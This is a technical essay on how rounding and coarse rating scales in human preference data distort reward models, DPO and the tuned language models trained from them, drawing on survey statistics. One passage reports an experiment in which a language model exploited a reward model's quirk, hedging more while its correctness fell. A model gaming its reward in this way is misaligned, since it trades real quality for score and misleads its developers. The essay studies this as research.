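With only three labels (0, 0.5 and 1), a preference of 0.7 is rounded to 0.5, and the fitted reward gap is zero. A preference of 0.8 is rounded to 1, which no finite gap can fit. Each training step changes the gap in proportion to the label minus the model's predicted probability. With a label of 0.8, that difference reaches zero at a gap of 1.386 and is negative beyond it. With a label of 1, the difference shrinks as the gap grows but stays positive.

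With five labels, 0.7 and 0.8 both round to 0.75, so the learned reward gap is 1.099 for both. That is 30% too large for 0.7 and 21% too small for 0.8. These errors are much milder, but 0.6 still rounds to 0.5, a tie, and 0.9 still rounds to 1, a certainty.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes the same runaway growth in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A preference probability of 1 implies an infinite reward gap, so the tuned model should never produce the losing response. The KL penalty can slow the approach to this result but cannot change it. The paper credits the argument to Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. In reward models, shared parameters and short training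 keep the gaps finite, so in practice the gap is too large by an unpredictable amount.

Disagreement among annotators reduces the bias here too. Suppose their estimates of the probability vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each annotator still picks the nearest label. With three labels, the fitted gap rises from zero to 0.64 for the 0.7 pair and falls from infinity to 1.70 for the 0.8 pair. With five labels, the gaps are 0.86 and 1.37, close to the true values of 0.85 and 1.39.

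Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives a vague phrase the definite value that the loss function requires. But it also asks annotators to estimate a percentage and match it to a short list of options, which encourages them to round to the nearest one. A binary choice avoids this problem because annotators only have to report their own preferences. If they are a representative sample and 80% of the population prefers a response, about 80% of the labels will favour it.

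When everyone slightly prefers the same response, the true preference probability is 1, which corresponds to an infinite reward gap. A developer who converts "slightly better" into 0.75 will instead fit a gap of 1.099. This estimate is biased only if the reward gap is supposed to represent the share of people who agree. For someone who wants rewards to reflect strength of preference, 1.099 may be a better number than infinity.

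### From the reward gap to the tuned model

In the standard setting, tuning maximises the reward minus β times the KL penalty. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) gives the exact solution, which it credits to Rafailov and colleagues. The new probability of a response is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β). For two responses to the same prompt, this means:

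new odds = original odds × exp(gap / β)

An error of e in the gap therefore multiplies the odds by a further exp(e/β). For example, suppose the original model produces two responses equally often and β is 0.5. If 70% of people prefer the first response, the true gap makes it 5.4 times as common as the second. With unanimous rounding, three labels leave the two equally common, while five make the first 9 times as common. If 80% prefer the first, the correct ratio is 16, but five labels again give 9.

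A smaller β greatly magnifies the effect of gap errors on the ratio between two responses, but can reduce their effect on what users see. At β = 0.05, even the gap for a 70% preference makes the better response 23 million times as common as the worse one. When only these two responses compete, users would not notice the difference between a ratio of millions and one of billions. A false tie still leaves the responses equally common, so with weak regularisation, lost gaps are likely to do more harm than gaps of the wrong size.

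Errors at the top of a pointwise scale are particularly concerning because tuning moves the language model towards high-scoring responses. In the earlier example, moderate disagreement left a gap of 0.16 between a good and an excellent response whose true difference was 1. At β = 0.5, this makes the excellent response 1.4 times as common as the good one, instead of 7.4 times. A small preference for something irrelevant could also outweigh the gap. If the reward model adds 0.3 for a confident tone, a good, confident response will score above an excellent, cautious one, although the true difference would have kept them in order.

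The formula describes the best solution to the tuning problem, but a limited training run may not reach that solution. Some algorithms also divide rewards by their spread within a group of responses, so multiplying all the gaps between rewards by the same factor has little effect. But rounding changes some gaps and not others, and rescaling doesn't remove that kind of error.

A larger annotation team does not remove a bias that its members share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to make this argument about annotators in distress. A systematic bias from shared working conditions can survive aggregation, enter the reward, and change how likely the tuned model is to give each response. The paper uses illustrative parameter values and does not discuss rounding, but annotators who all round the same way also share an error that averaging cannot remove.

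### When ties are better than small gaps

Some small gaps should be removed, though. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many reward models have the opposite problem and give different scores to equally good responses. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers to a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, but one popular reward model gave them scores of −1.3 and −19.3. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not win that year.

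Tuning can exploit such differences. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, one response was correct and the other incorrect. In the other 20%, the responses were equally correct, and the label favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". When they tuned a language model on the reward model's scores, the language model first improved at the task, then hedged more and more while its correctness fell.

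Their remedy is to group the scores after training. They run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then group responses whose scores are probably close together and replace each score with its group's rank. In the hedging experiment, this limited the overuse of hedging words and preserved the correct answers.

The 24 comparisons covered four existing reward models, three benchmarks and two values of β (0.01 and 0.05). Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and made no significant difference in the other 14. For example, it raised the MATH score with one reward model from 39.5 to 45.9 at β = 0.01. All the experiments started from one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used one reinforcement-learning algorithm.

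Viswanathan and colleagues group responses after training, with boundaries that depend on how uncertain the reward model is. A five-point form groups responses before training, at thresholds that may fall in the middle of a cluster of similar responses, so the Viswanathan method is not an argument for coarse ratings. The form can separate 3.4 from 3.6, which a good grouping would keep together, and merge 2.6 with 3.4, which a good grouping would separate.

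Their theory also assumes that quality comes in a limited number of distinct levels, because people can't perceive arbitrarily small differences. If that is right, and two responses belong to the same level, an equal rating is correct and a forced choice between them adds a meaningless preference. Rounding biases the reward only when it removes or exaggerates a difference that annotators perceive. A tie in the data does not show whether annotators perceived no difference or rounding removed one they did perceive.

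### Treating categories as equally spaced numbers

The calculations for pointwise ratings assumed that the thresholds are one step apart. Squared error likewise treats the difference between labels of 4 and 5 as equal to the difference between 3 and 4. But annotators may need to see a much greater improvement to raise a rating from 4 to 5 than from 3 to 4.

Suppose responses with ratings of 3, 4 and 5 have typical latent qualities of 3, 4 and 6. One response receives a 4 from everyone. Another receives a 3 from 55% of annotators and a 5 from the rest. The average ratings are 4 and 3.9, so a reward model trained with squared error scores the first response higher. The average latent qualities are 4 and 4.35, so the second should score higher.

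In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) studied this mistake in psychology. They examined articles in three leading journals that mentioned Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordered categories treated them as ordinary numbers. *Ordinal Models*, an introduction to the alternatives, puts the number of articles at 68.

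Liddell and Kruschke show that this practice can produce false alarms, where an analysis finds a difference that does not exist, and misses, where it fails to find a real one. It can also reverse the order of two groups. In one of their examples, one film has the higher average star rating, but a model designed for ordered categories clearly ranks the other film higher and fits the ratings better.

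Such errors can occur even with equally spaced thresholds, if people agree more about one response than another. For example, on the five-point scale, judgements of response F might be centred on 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those of response G on 5 with a standard deviation of 2. G has the higher average latent quality, but its average rating is 4.23, compared with 4.57 for F. Annotators who love G can give it no more than a 5, while those who dislike it can rate it as low as 1. If F were also centred on 5, its average rating would be 4.84, about 0.6 higher than G's, even though their average latent quality would be equal.

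In this example, a direct comparison would correctly rank G above F. If judgements of the two responses are independent, about 58% of annotators prefer G, so a Bradley–Terry model would give it the higher score. A developer might still prefer F because fewer people dislike it, but that is a choice about whose preferences should count, and the upper limit of a rating scale is a poor basis for that choice.

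Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordered ratings does not solve these problems. This is consistent with the earlier result that disagreement cancels rounding, which holds only when the steps are equal and the ratings are away from the ends of the scale. They recommend the ordered probit model, which estimates the thresholds on a latent scale and assumes normal noise around each latent value. The ordered logit model assumes logistic noise instead, and Afsharrad and colleagues use it to learn the thresholds between grades of preference. According to Liddell and Kruschke, an analysis that treats the categories as numbers offers no sure way to detect the errors it causes, so developers cannot rely on it to tell whether they need an ordered model.

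## What existing preference datasets show

The damage from rounding depends on how annotators behave and how developers use the labels. Few published datasets let researchers check this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that researchers typically see only the prompt, the responses and which response won, so they cannot tell whether a judgement was rounded. Two exceptions are HelpSteer2-Preference, which has both ratings and graded comparisons of the same responses, and PRISM, which has scores from a slider with 100 positions.

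### Pairs with equal ratings

In about 27% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, both responses had the same helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues found that annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of these ties. The percentages they published imply the following breakdown:

| | Preference for one response | Preference label of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal helpfulness scores | 12% of pairs | 15% |
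| Different helpfulness scores | 66% | 7% |

The ratings were therefore tied in about one pair in eight where the comparison recorded a preference. In a smaller number of pairs, the ratings differed but the comparison was 0.

The two kinds of label match closely. The difference in helpfulness scores correlates at 0.90 with the preference label, and in 93.4% of the pairs with the strongest preferences, the scores differ by three or four points. But the same people gave both labels in one sitting, rating the responses before stating a preference. Someone who has just rated two responses 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the second, so the correlation partly reflects people's wish to be consistent.

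Wang and colleagues see the 45.5% as support for their hypothesis that comparisons can separate responses that share a rating. They are probably partly right, but some of these ties come from rounding rather than from the five-point scale itself. The helpfulness scores are rounded averages, so responses that average 2.67 and 3.33 both get a 3.

Chance could also produce many of the preferences. The form had no "equal" option, three to five people labelled each pair, and the team kept only the three most similar labels. Suppose annotators see no difference and toss a coin between "response 1 is slightly better" and "response 2 is slightly better". With three annotators, all three agree a quarter of the time. With four, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always agree. Coin tosses alone could therefore produce a figure like 45.5%. The individual labels would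 test this better, because real preferences should produce more lopsided splits than coin tosses.

### How processing rounds the labels again

For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result. They also dropped the 10% of pairs whose three most similar labels spanned more than two points, and then the 22% whose rounded average was 0. This left 7,118 pairs, roughly 70% of the total.

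| Labels given | Labels kept | Average | Recorded label | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +2 | all three | 1.33 | +1 | Yes |
| +1, +1, +3 | all three | 1.67 | +2 | Yes |
| −1, +1, +1 | all three | 0.33 | 0 | No |
| −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 | 1 | +1 | Yes |
| −3, −1, +2, +3 | −1, +2, +3 | 1.33 | none (too spread out) | No |

This is a second round of coarsening, and it can produce labels that nobody chose. For example, +1, +1 and +3 become +2.

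The limit on spread also means that, apart from the small share of pairs with fewer than three usable labels, every 0 in the dataset is a two-to-one split between people who slightly preferred one response and people who slightly preferred the other. Labels of −1 and +2 are already three points apart, so three labels that favour different responses can pass the filter only if each is −1 or +1.

Wang and colleagues excluded these pairs because an average near zero suggests low confidence, and such pairs could add noise to training. But if the whole population were split two to one, the correct Bradley–Terry reward gap would be log 2, or about 0.69, rather than zero.

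Without the zeros, the three labels kept for each pair always favour the same response. Even a three-to-two split among five annotators can enter the training set as a unanimous +1. A reward model trained on these labels gets no direct evidence of the rate of disagreement, which determines the size of the Bradley–Terry reward gap between two responses.

### Agreement before and after filtering

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

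κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' labels for the same pair) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Squaring the difference between two labels makes large disagreements count for much more. Labels of −1 and +1 differ by 2, which contributes 4 to the average, while −3 and +3 differ by 6 and contribute 36.

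The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. Keeping the three most similar labels and dropping the widely spread pairs raised it to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878.

No annotator added or changed a label, so the entire rise in kappa comes from discarding labels. Some of the discarded labels were surely careless mistakes, and removing those improves the dataset. Others were probably honest minority opinions, and removing them also raises kappa.

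Even meaningless labels would score well after this treatment. Suppose three annotators pick one of the six levels at random for every pair. Their raw kappa is 0. Dropping pairs with a spread of more than two points raises it to 0.83, and dropping the zeros raises it to 0.86, close to the published figures. (If kappa counts the six levels as equally spaced steps, with −1 and +1 one step apart, the results are 0.76 and 0.77.)

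However, the real labels are clearly not random, because the filters removed only about 30% of the real pairs and would remove 75% of the random ones. The raw kappa of 0.489 and the share of pairs that survive filtering are therefore better evidence of label quality than the final kappa of 0.878.

### Discarding the weaker preferences

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators chose the better of two responses and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta used only the pairs in the top two levels for reward modelling and direct preference optimisation, and discarded pairs with similar responses.

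If the loss used only the direction of each preference, the four-level scale served only as a filter. The same rule would keep about 45% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, because a third have a slight preference and another 22% are rated 0.

Developers have good reason to be strict about quality. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes two of the first general-purpose preference datasets as low in quality, partly because they relied on crowdworkers or volunteers with limited quality controls. But a weak preference can reflect careful judgment, since two excellent responses may differ only slightly and the most attentive annotators may be the ones who say so.

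Filtering by strength also removes close pairs from the training set, so the reward model gets little direct training in ranking similar responses. It often has to do this during tuning, when it ranks several responses from the same language model.

### Scores from a hidden scale

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected fine-grained ratings without asking annotators to choose a number. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, of whom 1,396 went on to talk with language models. These participants rated 68,371 responses from 21 models on a visual analogue scale, moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it, so that earlier numbers would not influence later ones.

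The published scores spike at 1, 50 and 100 and are spread smoothly in between. They show no sign of the clustering at other multiples of 5 and 10 that appears when survey respondents give percentages. Kirk and colleagues suggest that hiding the number may be the reason. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not test a version with visible numbers.

Kirk and colleagues attribute the spike at 50 to people who did not move the slider, which started there. A 50 can therefore mean that someone judged the response average or that they did not rate it. The spikes at 1 and 100 come from people who pushed the slider all the way to one end.

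Ratings on a 100-point slider can be smoothly distributed even if annotators distinguish only a few levels of quality. An annotator who thinks only "fairly good" may drag the slider roughly three-quarters of the way, landing on 73 one time and 78 the next. This imprecision spreads out ratings that would otherwise cluster at one value. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is more demanding than a simple choice and adds noise, and they used a tie threshold of 5 points when they ranked the models.

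Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested how slider scores relate to stated preferences. Using 100 PRISM prompts with two responses each, they had 94 new participants rate the responses on the same kind of hidden scale, either as text or as speech. Participants also chose the response they preferred or declared a tie. For text, the two responses' scores differed by an average of 3.3 points when participants declared a tie and 41.7 when they declared a preference.

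The median difference for a declared preference was 34 points. On a five-point scale with thresholds every 20 points, any two scores more than 20 points apart get different ratings, so converting to that scale would preserve more than half of these preferences. For speech, where the median difference was 20 points, only about half would be certain to be preserved.

More of them might be lost with the responses that developers compare today. PRISM's models dated from 2023 and varied widely in quality, which makes large differences more likely. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants compared two responses from the same model, and their scores differed less. These same-model comparisons are closer to what a reward model has to score during tuning.

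Fine scores from one person are also unreliable. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. For text, it was 0.24 for a single participant and 0.74 for the average of about nine participants. Individual taste and random error therefore affect one person's score much more than rounding to the nearest 5 would.

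### Round numbers in human and AI scores

No one appears to have published a count of how often human annotators' scores fall on multiples of 5 or 10. PRISM is poorly suited to such a count because its participants never saw a number. The best test would use a dataset in which annotators typed scores from 0 to 100 and each annotator has an identifier. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that annotators heap their scores on round numbers comes from surveys about other subjects.

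The evidence for AI judges is more direct. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), models that scored text from 1 to 100 mostly gave scores between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers and too many 90s and 95s. A model that graded 1,000 student essays for *CBEval* (2024) also favoured multiples of 5. On shorter scales, the favoured number depends on the model. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge that favours 4. When *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) asked models for random numbers within a scoring range, Llama and Prometheus leaned towards the highest scores, while Qwen and Mistral often gave a 1. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), reversing the numbers on a scale while keeping the description of each level changed every judge's scores to some degree. However,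 models don't favour round numbers in every task. When asked only to pick a number up to 100, the tuned models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) almost never picked a multiple of 10.

### When annotators contradict themselves

Fine-grained scores are only useful if they reflect stable preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many scores do not. It recommends that developers check whether annotators have a preference before deciding how to combine their answers. Its evidence comes from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

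In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The team selected only cases where the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, so these cases do not show how often people contradict themselves. In a broader comparison that allowed near-duplicates, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) differed by that much. In a robustness check of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts, 55% did, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs count as repeats.

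The slider may explain some of the contradictions. Several published examples include a 50, which could be an unmoved slider. Participants also sometimes compared two responses from the same model, so identical replies to a simple greeting may have appeared side by side. A person who moved only one slider would then seem to have changed their mind. Both explanations are inferred from PRISM's design, and neither accounts for a pair of scores such as 89 and 15.

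Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a plain fact. They attributed another 14 to preferences people formed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They acknowledge that this sorting relied on interpretation and that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

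### The effect of removing inconsistent annotators

In the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering inconsistent annotators out of PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the mean rating by 13.2 points. The annotators rated prompts rather than responses, but developers could use similar judgements in safety training.

According to the appendix, the second figure, 13.2 points, is the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If each half gave a similar number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

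The verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Since keeping only the less consistent annotators also changed many verdicts, inconsistency is probably not the only cause. Small panels are unstable, and the cut-off of 50 is the number that people in surveys use most when they round.

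Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency also has a weakness that matters for rounding. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that annotator's ratings. A high ratio counts as inconsistent.

But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives every self-harm prompt 100 has no variance within that theme, and so looks more consistent than one who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones. Filtering by this ratio could therefore favour people who rate coarsely. Coarse rating could also help explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher ratings, since people who put whole themes at 100 would score well on consistency and raise that group's average.

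Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

### Whether small differences carry information

Recording differences of 2 or 3 points can be useful even if people often contradict themselves by 15, because random errors cancel in an average. For a single label, recording such small differences is largely pointless.

PluriHarms includes two prompts about how to reverse-engineer an app, one on behalf of a security researcher and the other from a student of penetration testing. Of the 90 people who rated both, 22% gave them scores more than 30 points apart. But the individual errors almost completely cancelled out in the mean ratings, which were 48.2 and 49.3.

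Rating errors do not always cancel when averaged. Researchers judged two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems to be equally dangerous, but the requests' mean ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording pushed many raters in the same direction, so a larger panel would reproduce that difference more precisely.

Weak preferences between responses can be informative in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They want developers to distinguish such people from those who have no preference and those whose answers follow irrelevant features such as wording or order.

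In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants confirmed 58.6% of their "slightly better" choices, which gives a rough idea of how much a weak label is worth. Suppose a person reports their usual preference with probability p each time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then:

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.586 when p is about 0.71, so a single "slightly better" would match the person's usual preference about 71% of the time. If nine people shared that preference and were equally reliable, a majority would choose the response they usually prefer 91% of the time. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on 29 choices and assumes they were all equally difficult. Still, a label that is right 71% of the time is worth having if a developer can collect several or give it less weight than a strong preference label.

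Weak labels, however, are more exposed to irrelevant influences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 55.6% of slight preferences favoured the second response, compared with 51.6% of stronger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second response may have come from a better model more often, or that people favour what they read last. Broukhim and colleagues found evidence of such an order effect in their own study, where participants rated the second response 2.6 points higher on average. A shift that small would hardly ever reverse a 40-point difference, but it could easily reverse a 2-point one. Randomising the order stops this bias from consistently favouring one kind of response.

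More repeated ratings of the same items would show which small differences are stable, but few datasets include them. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years, but the participants had new conversations with different models. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person.

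Such repeats could also separate rounding from random error on a scale with visible numbers. An annotator who rates the same response 70 every time, and also gives 70 to slightly better and slightly worse responses, is probably rounding. One who rates the same response 66, 73 and 70 is using the whole scale, but imprecisely.

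## Survey methods for rounded and interval-censored answers

Survey statisticians have several methods for analysing answers that people have probably rounded. The methods differ mainly in how much they assume about the rounding and the underlying values. The most cautious methods give a range that is often too wide to be useful, and the others give a single estimate that can be wrong if their assumptions are wrong. None of the survey papers discussed here applies its method to reward models, so the applications to annotators are inferences.

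### Bounds

The most cautious method replaces each answer with an interval, without assuming where in it the true value lies. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* proposed using a person's answers to other questions to decide how wide the interval should be, and Giustinelli and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. For the person who answers 5, 30, 60 and 85, and so rounds more finely near the ends, the procedure replaces 5 with the interval from 2.5 to 7.5, 30 with 25 to 35, 60 with 55 to 65, and 85 with 82.5 to 87.5.

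For an annotator who always rounds to the nearest 10, a 70 for response A means a latent quality between 65 and 75, and a 60 for response B means one between 55 and 65. A's lead could be anything from 0 to 20 points. If a thousand such annotators give the same two scores, the average lead could still be anything from 0 to 20, because their rounding errors could all go in the same direction. If explanations with a comparison score 4 points higher on average than explanations without one, the true difference lies between −6 and 14, so the comparison could help or hurt.

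These bounds are wide because they allow for every rounding error going in the same direction, in which case rounding to the nearest 10 could shift an average by up to 5 points. The shift was at most about 0.02 in the earlier example of normally distributed judgements, and the difference comes entirely from that example's assumption about how judgements vary.

The intervals can also be too narrow. Because the method needs only two fine answers, a person who once said 35 and once said 45 gets a narrow interval around every answer of 50. Giustinelli and colleagues assume that people have an exact belief, but note that the method still works for a vague belief if the interval covers the whole range the person considers possible. Often it won't, since the median range in the dementia survey was twice as wide as the interval for someone who rounds to the nearest 10.

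### Interval regression

Interval regression adds an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose judgements of a response are normally distributed around a prediction m, with standard deviation s. The probability that a judgement falls between a and b is then:

Φ((b − m)/s) − Φ((a − m)/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The loss is the negative logarithm of the recorded interval's probability. Fitting the model means choosing the predictions, and usually s, that make the recorded intervals most probable.

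If a rating of 70 stands for the interval from 65 to 75 and s = 10, a prediction of 70 gives this interval a probability of 0.383, a prediction of 66 gives 0.356, and a prediction of 50 gives 0.061. The loss therefore varies little between predictions inside the interval but is much higher for one far outside it.

This loss is most useful at the ends of a scale. On the five-point scale with a last threshold at 4.5, a rating of 5 means any latent quality above 4.5. For a response rated 5, squared error penalises predictions of 6 and 4 equally, while interval regression with s = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.001 for 6 and 1.84 for 4. The model can therefore score an excellent response above 5, the highest rating on the form.

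However, the model has to learn from the data how far above the form's top rating of 5 a response should score. At a latent quality of 6 and s = 0.5, only about one rating in 740 is below 5. A developer with ten ratings of a response would usually see ten 5s whether its quality was 6 or 7. The model could distinguish these two levels of quality only by learning from other responses what makes a response better, or by relying heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

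Interval regression also requires a known interval for each answer. Ordered models such as ordered logit estimate the thresholds of a five-point scale, but they assume that all respondents share the same thresholds. On a 100-point scale, the interval is hard to determine because an answer of 70 can stand for more than one.

### Summing over rounding regimes

A 70 might be exact, or rounded to the nearest 5 or 10. These units are the possible rounding regimes. Coarse-data models, which build on the framework of Heitjan and Rubin, add up the probability of the report under each regime that could have produced it:

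P(report t) = Σ over g of ∫ f(z) · P(g | z) dz, for z from t − g/2 to t + g/2

Here, z is the latent value, f(z) is its assumed distribution, and P(g | z) is the chance that someone with that value rounds to the nearest g. If the possible units are 1, 5 and 10, a report of 53 has one term in the sum, 55 has two and 50 has three.

*Exposure Effects on Count Outcomes with Observational Data* uses a simple version with two regimes, in which people either report exactly or round to one known unit. If the choice does not depend on the true value, a short formula recovers the mean:

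true mean = (mean report − (1 − π) × mean of the reports after rounding them all) / π

The share of people who report exactly is π. The formula works because rounding an already rounded number to the same unit doesn't change it, so the analyst can round every report to find what the mean would have been if everyone had rounded. Suppose all annotators judge a response to be worth 47, and half of them round it to 50. The mean report is 48.5, and the mean after rounding every report is 50. The formula then gives (48.5 − 0.5 × 50)/0.5 = 47.

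The formula can increase the error if the choice to round depends on the value. In the earlier example, heavier smokers rounded more often, and the mean report was 19.2 when the true mean was 20. Overall, 60% reported exactly, and rounding every report would give a mean of 20, so the corrected mean is (19.2 − 0.4 × 20)/0.6 = 18.7, which is further from the true mean than the uncorrected 19.2.

*Exposure Effects on Count Outcomes with Observational Data* simulates both situations. In the first, 40% of people reported exactly, whatever their count. In the second, 50% of people with counts below 5 reported exactly, but only 20% of everyone else did. Ignoring the heaping caused considerable bias in both. In the second, methods that assumed the choice to report exactly was unrelated to the count were generally biased too. But one that modelled the full distribution of counts given each person's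 characteristics, instead of adjusting an average, did about as well as a method that allowed for the relationship.

Wang and Heitjan's 2008 model of cigarette counts let the probability of each regime change smoothly with the true count, and later researchers have extended it. The cigarette-diary study by Wang and colleagues added a term for each person's tendency to round. Crawford and colleagues relaxed the assumption that people always round to the nearest multiple, which implies that a report of 35 in multiples of 5 must come from a true count of 33 to 37. They instead treat the report as the end of a random walk that starts at the true count and is drawn towards nearby round numbers. One parameter controls how strongly round numbers attract the walk, and another controls how far it spreads through faulty memory. From 49, the walk is more likely to move to 50 than to 45, but either is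 possible.

### Imputing the unrounded values

Analysts can also use a fitted regime model to generate plausible unrounded values. In this method, called multiple imputation, they draw many complete sets of unrounded values, calculate the quantity of interest from each set as they would from ordinary data, and average the results. Heitjan and Rubin applied it to rounded ages in 1990.

Bertarelli and Gardini developed a version for official statistics and tried it on PASSI, Italy's continuous survey of health behaviour among adults aged 18 to 69. Their model has three regimes: 1, 5 and 10 cigarettes. The regimes follow an ordered logistic model in which rounding can become coarser as consumption rises:

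P(unit 1) = σ(c₁ + k log z)

P(unit 1 or 5) = σ(c₂ + k log z), with c₂ > c₁

The remaining probability belongs to unit 10. When k is negative, heavier smokers round more coarsely, and the fitted model showed this pattern. The method then draws latent values for each smoker from the intervals compatible with the report, giving more weight to values more likely under the fitted model. A report of 20 could produce a draw of 16.8 in one set and 21.3 in the next. Both the model and the final estimates use survey weights.

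The total variance of an estimate combines the usual sampling variance, averaged over the imputed datasets, and the variance of the estimate across those datasets, which measures the uncertainty due to rounding.

Italian health statistics commonly define a heavy smoker as someone who smokes 20 or more cigarettes a day, so the cut-off is also a favourite number for rounding. The correction had very different effects on different statistics:

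| Among daily smokers | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share smoking 20 or more a day | 23% | 12% |
| Mean cigarettes a day | 11.80 | 11.83 |
| Median | 10.00 | 10.96 |
| Third quartile | 15.00 | 15.99 |

Correcting for rounding lowers the share of heavy smokers by almost half because rounding errors at the cut-off only add people to that group. Someone who smokes 17 cigarettes may say 20 and count as a heavy smoker, while someone who smokes 23 and says 20 still counts as one. The same errors largely cancel in the mean. Rounding accounted for about 5% of the variance of the mean and about 30% of the variance of the heavy-smoker share.

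Bertarelli and Gardini also changed the definition from "20 or more" to "more than 20" in the whole population, including non-smokers. The uncorrected rate fell markedly because it no longer included the people who reported exactly 20. The corrected rate hardly changed.

This stability is desirable, but it does not prove that the corrected rate is right. The model treats cigarette consumption as continuous, so almost nobody in the imputed data smokes exactly 20. If many Italians do smoke exactly one pack a day, the correction wrongly moves some of them below the cut-off. The American diaries showed almost no heaping, which suggests that smoking exactly a pack a day is uncommon. But PASSI asks for average daily consumption, and the diaries covered only 236 people.

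In simulations, Bertarelli and Gardini could compare the estimates with the truth. They drew 250 samples from an artificial population of 17,500 smokers and rounded the counts in two ways:

| Estimate of the heavy-smoker share | Rounding depends on the count | Rounding does not depend on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74% too high | 35% too high |
| Corrected | Close to the truth | Close to the truth |

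The simulated population came from a mixture of two lognormal distributions. A correction that wrongly assumed a single lognormal distribution still removed most of the bias. In the PASSI data, the single distribution also fitted the reports less well but gave very similar heavy-smoker rates. The method therefore tolerated some error in the assumed distribution of consumption, but the simulations did not test errors in the rounding model, which always had the correct form.

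The smoking results suggest that rounding matters most for reward models when a developer applies a cut-off. If a safety team calls a prompt harmful when an annotator scores it above 50, every prompt with a score rounded to 50 is labelled not harmful, and changing the rule to "50 or above" relabels them all as harmful. A reward model trained with squared error learns average ratings, which may need much less correction, except for narrow types of response whose rounding errors do not cancel.

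Imputing annotators' scores before training would not separate two responses that both received a 70, unless the imputation used other information about them. The draws for both would come from the same distribution, so they would have the same average. Recovering a difference requires a model that connects the latent value to the text of the response, as a reward model does.

### A proposed likelihood for reward models

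The survey likelihood needs few changes to fit a reward model. Let r be the score that the reward model predicts for a response, and assume that annotators' unrounded judgements vary around r with standard deviation s. If annotator j rounds to unit g with probability w(j, g), the probability of a report t is:

P(t) = Σ over g of w(j, g) · [Φ((t + g/2 − r)/s) − Φ((t − g/2 − r)/s)]

The sum includes only units that divide t. At the ends of the scale, the outer bound becomes infinite, so a rating of 100 can stand for any latent quality above its lower bound. If rounding depends on latent quality, w must too, and the bracket becomes an integral. This is a proposal based on the survey models, not an established way to train reward models.

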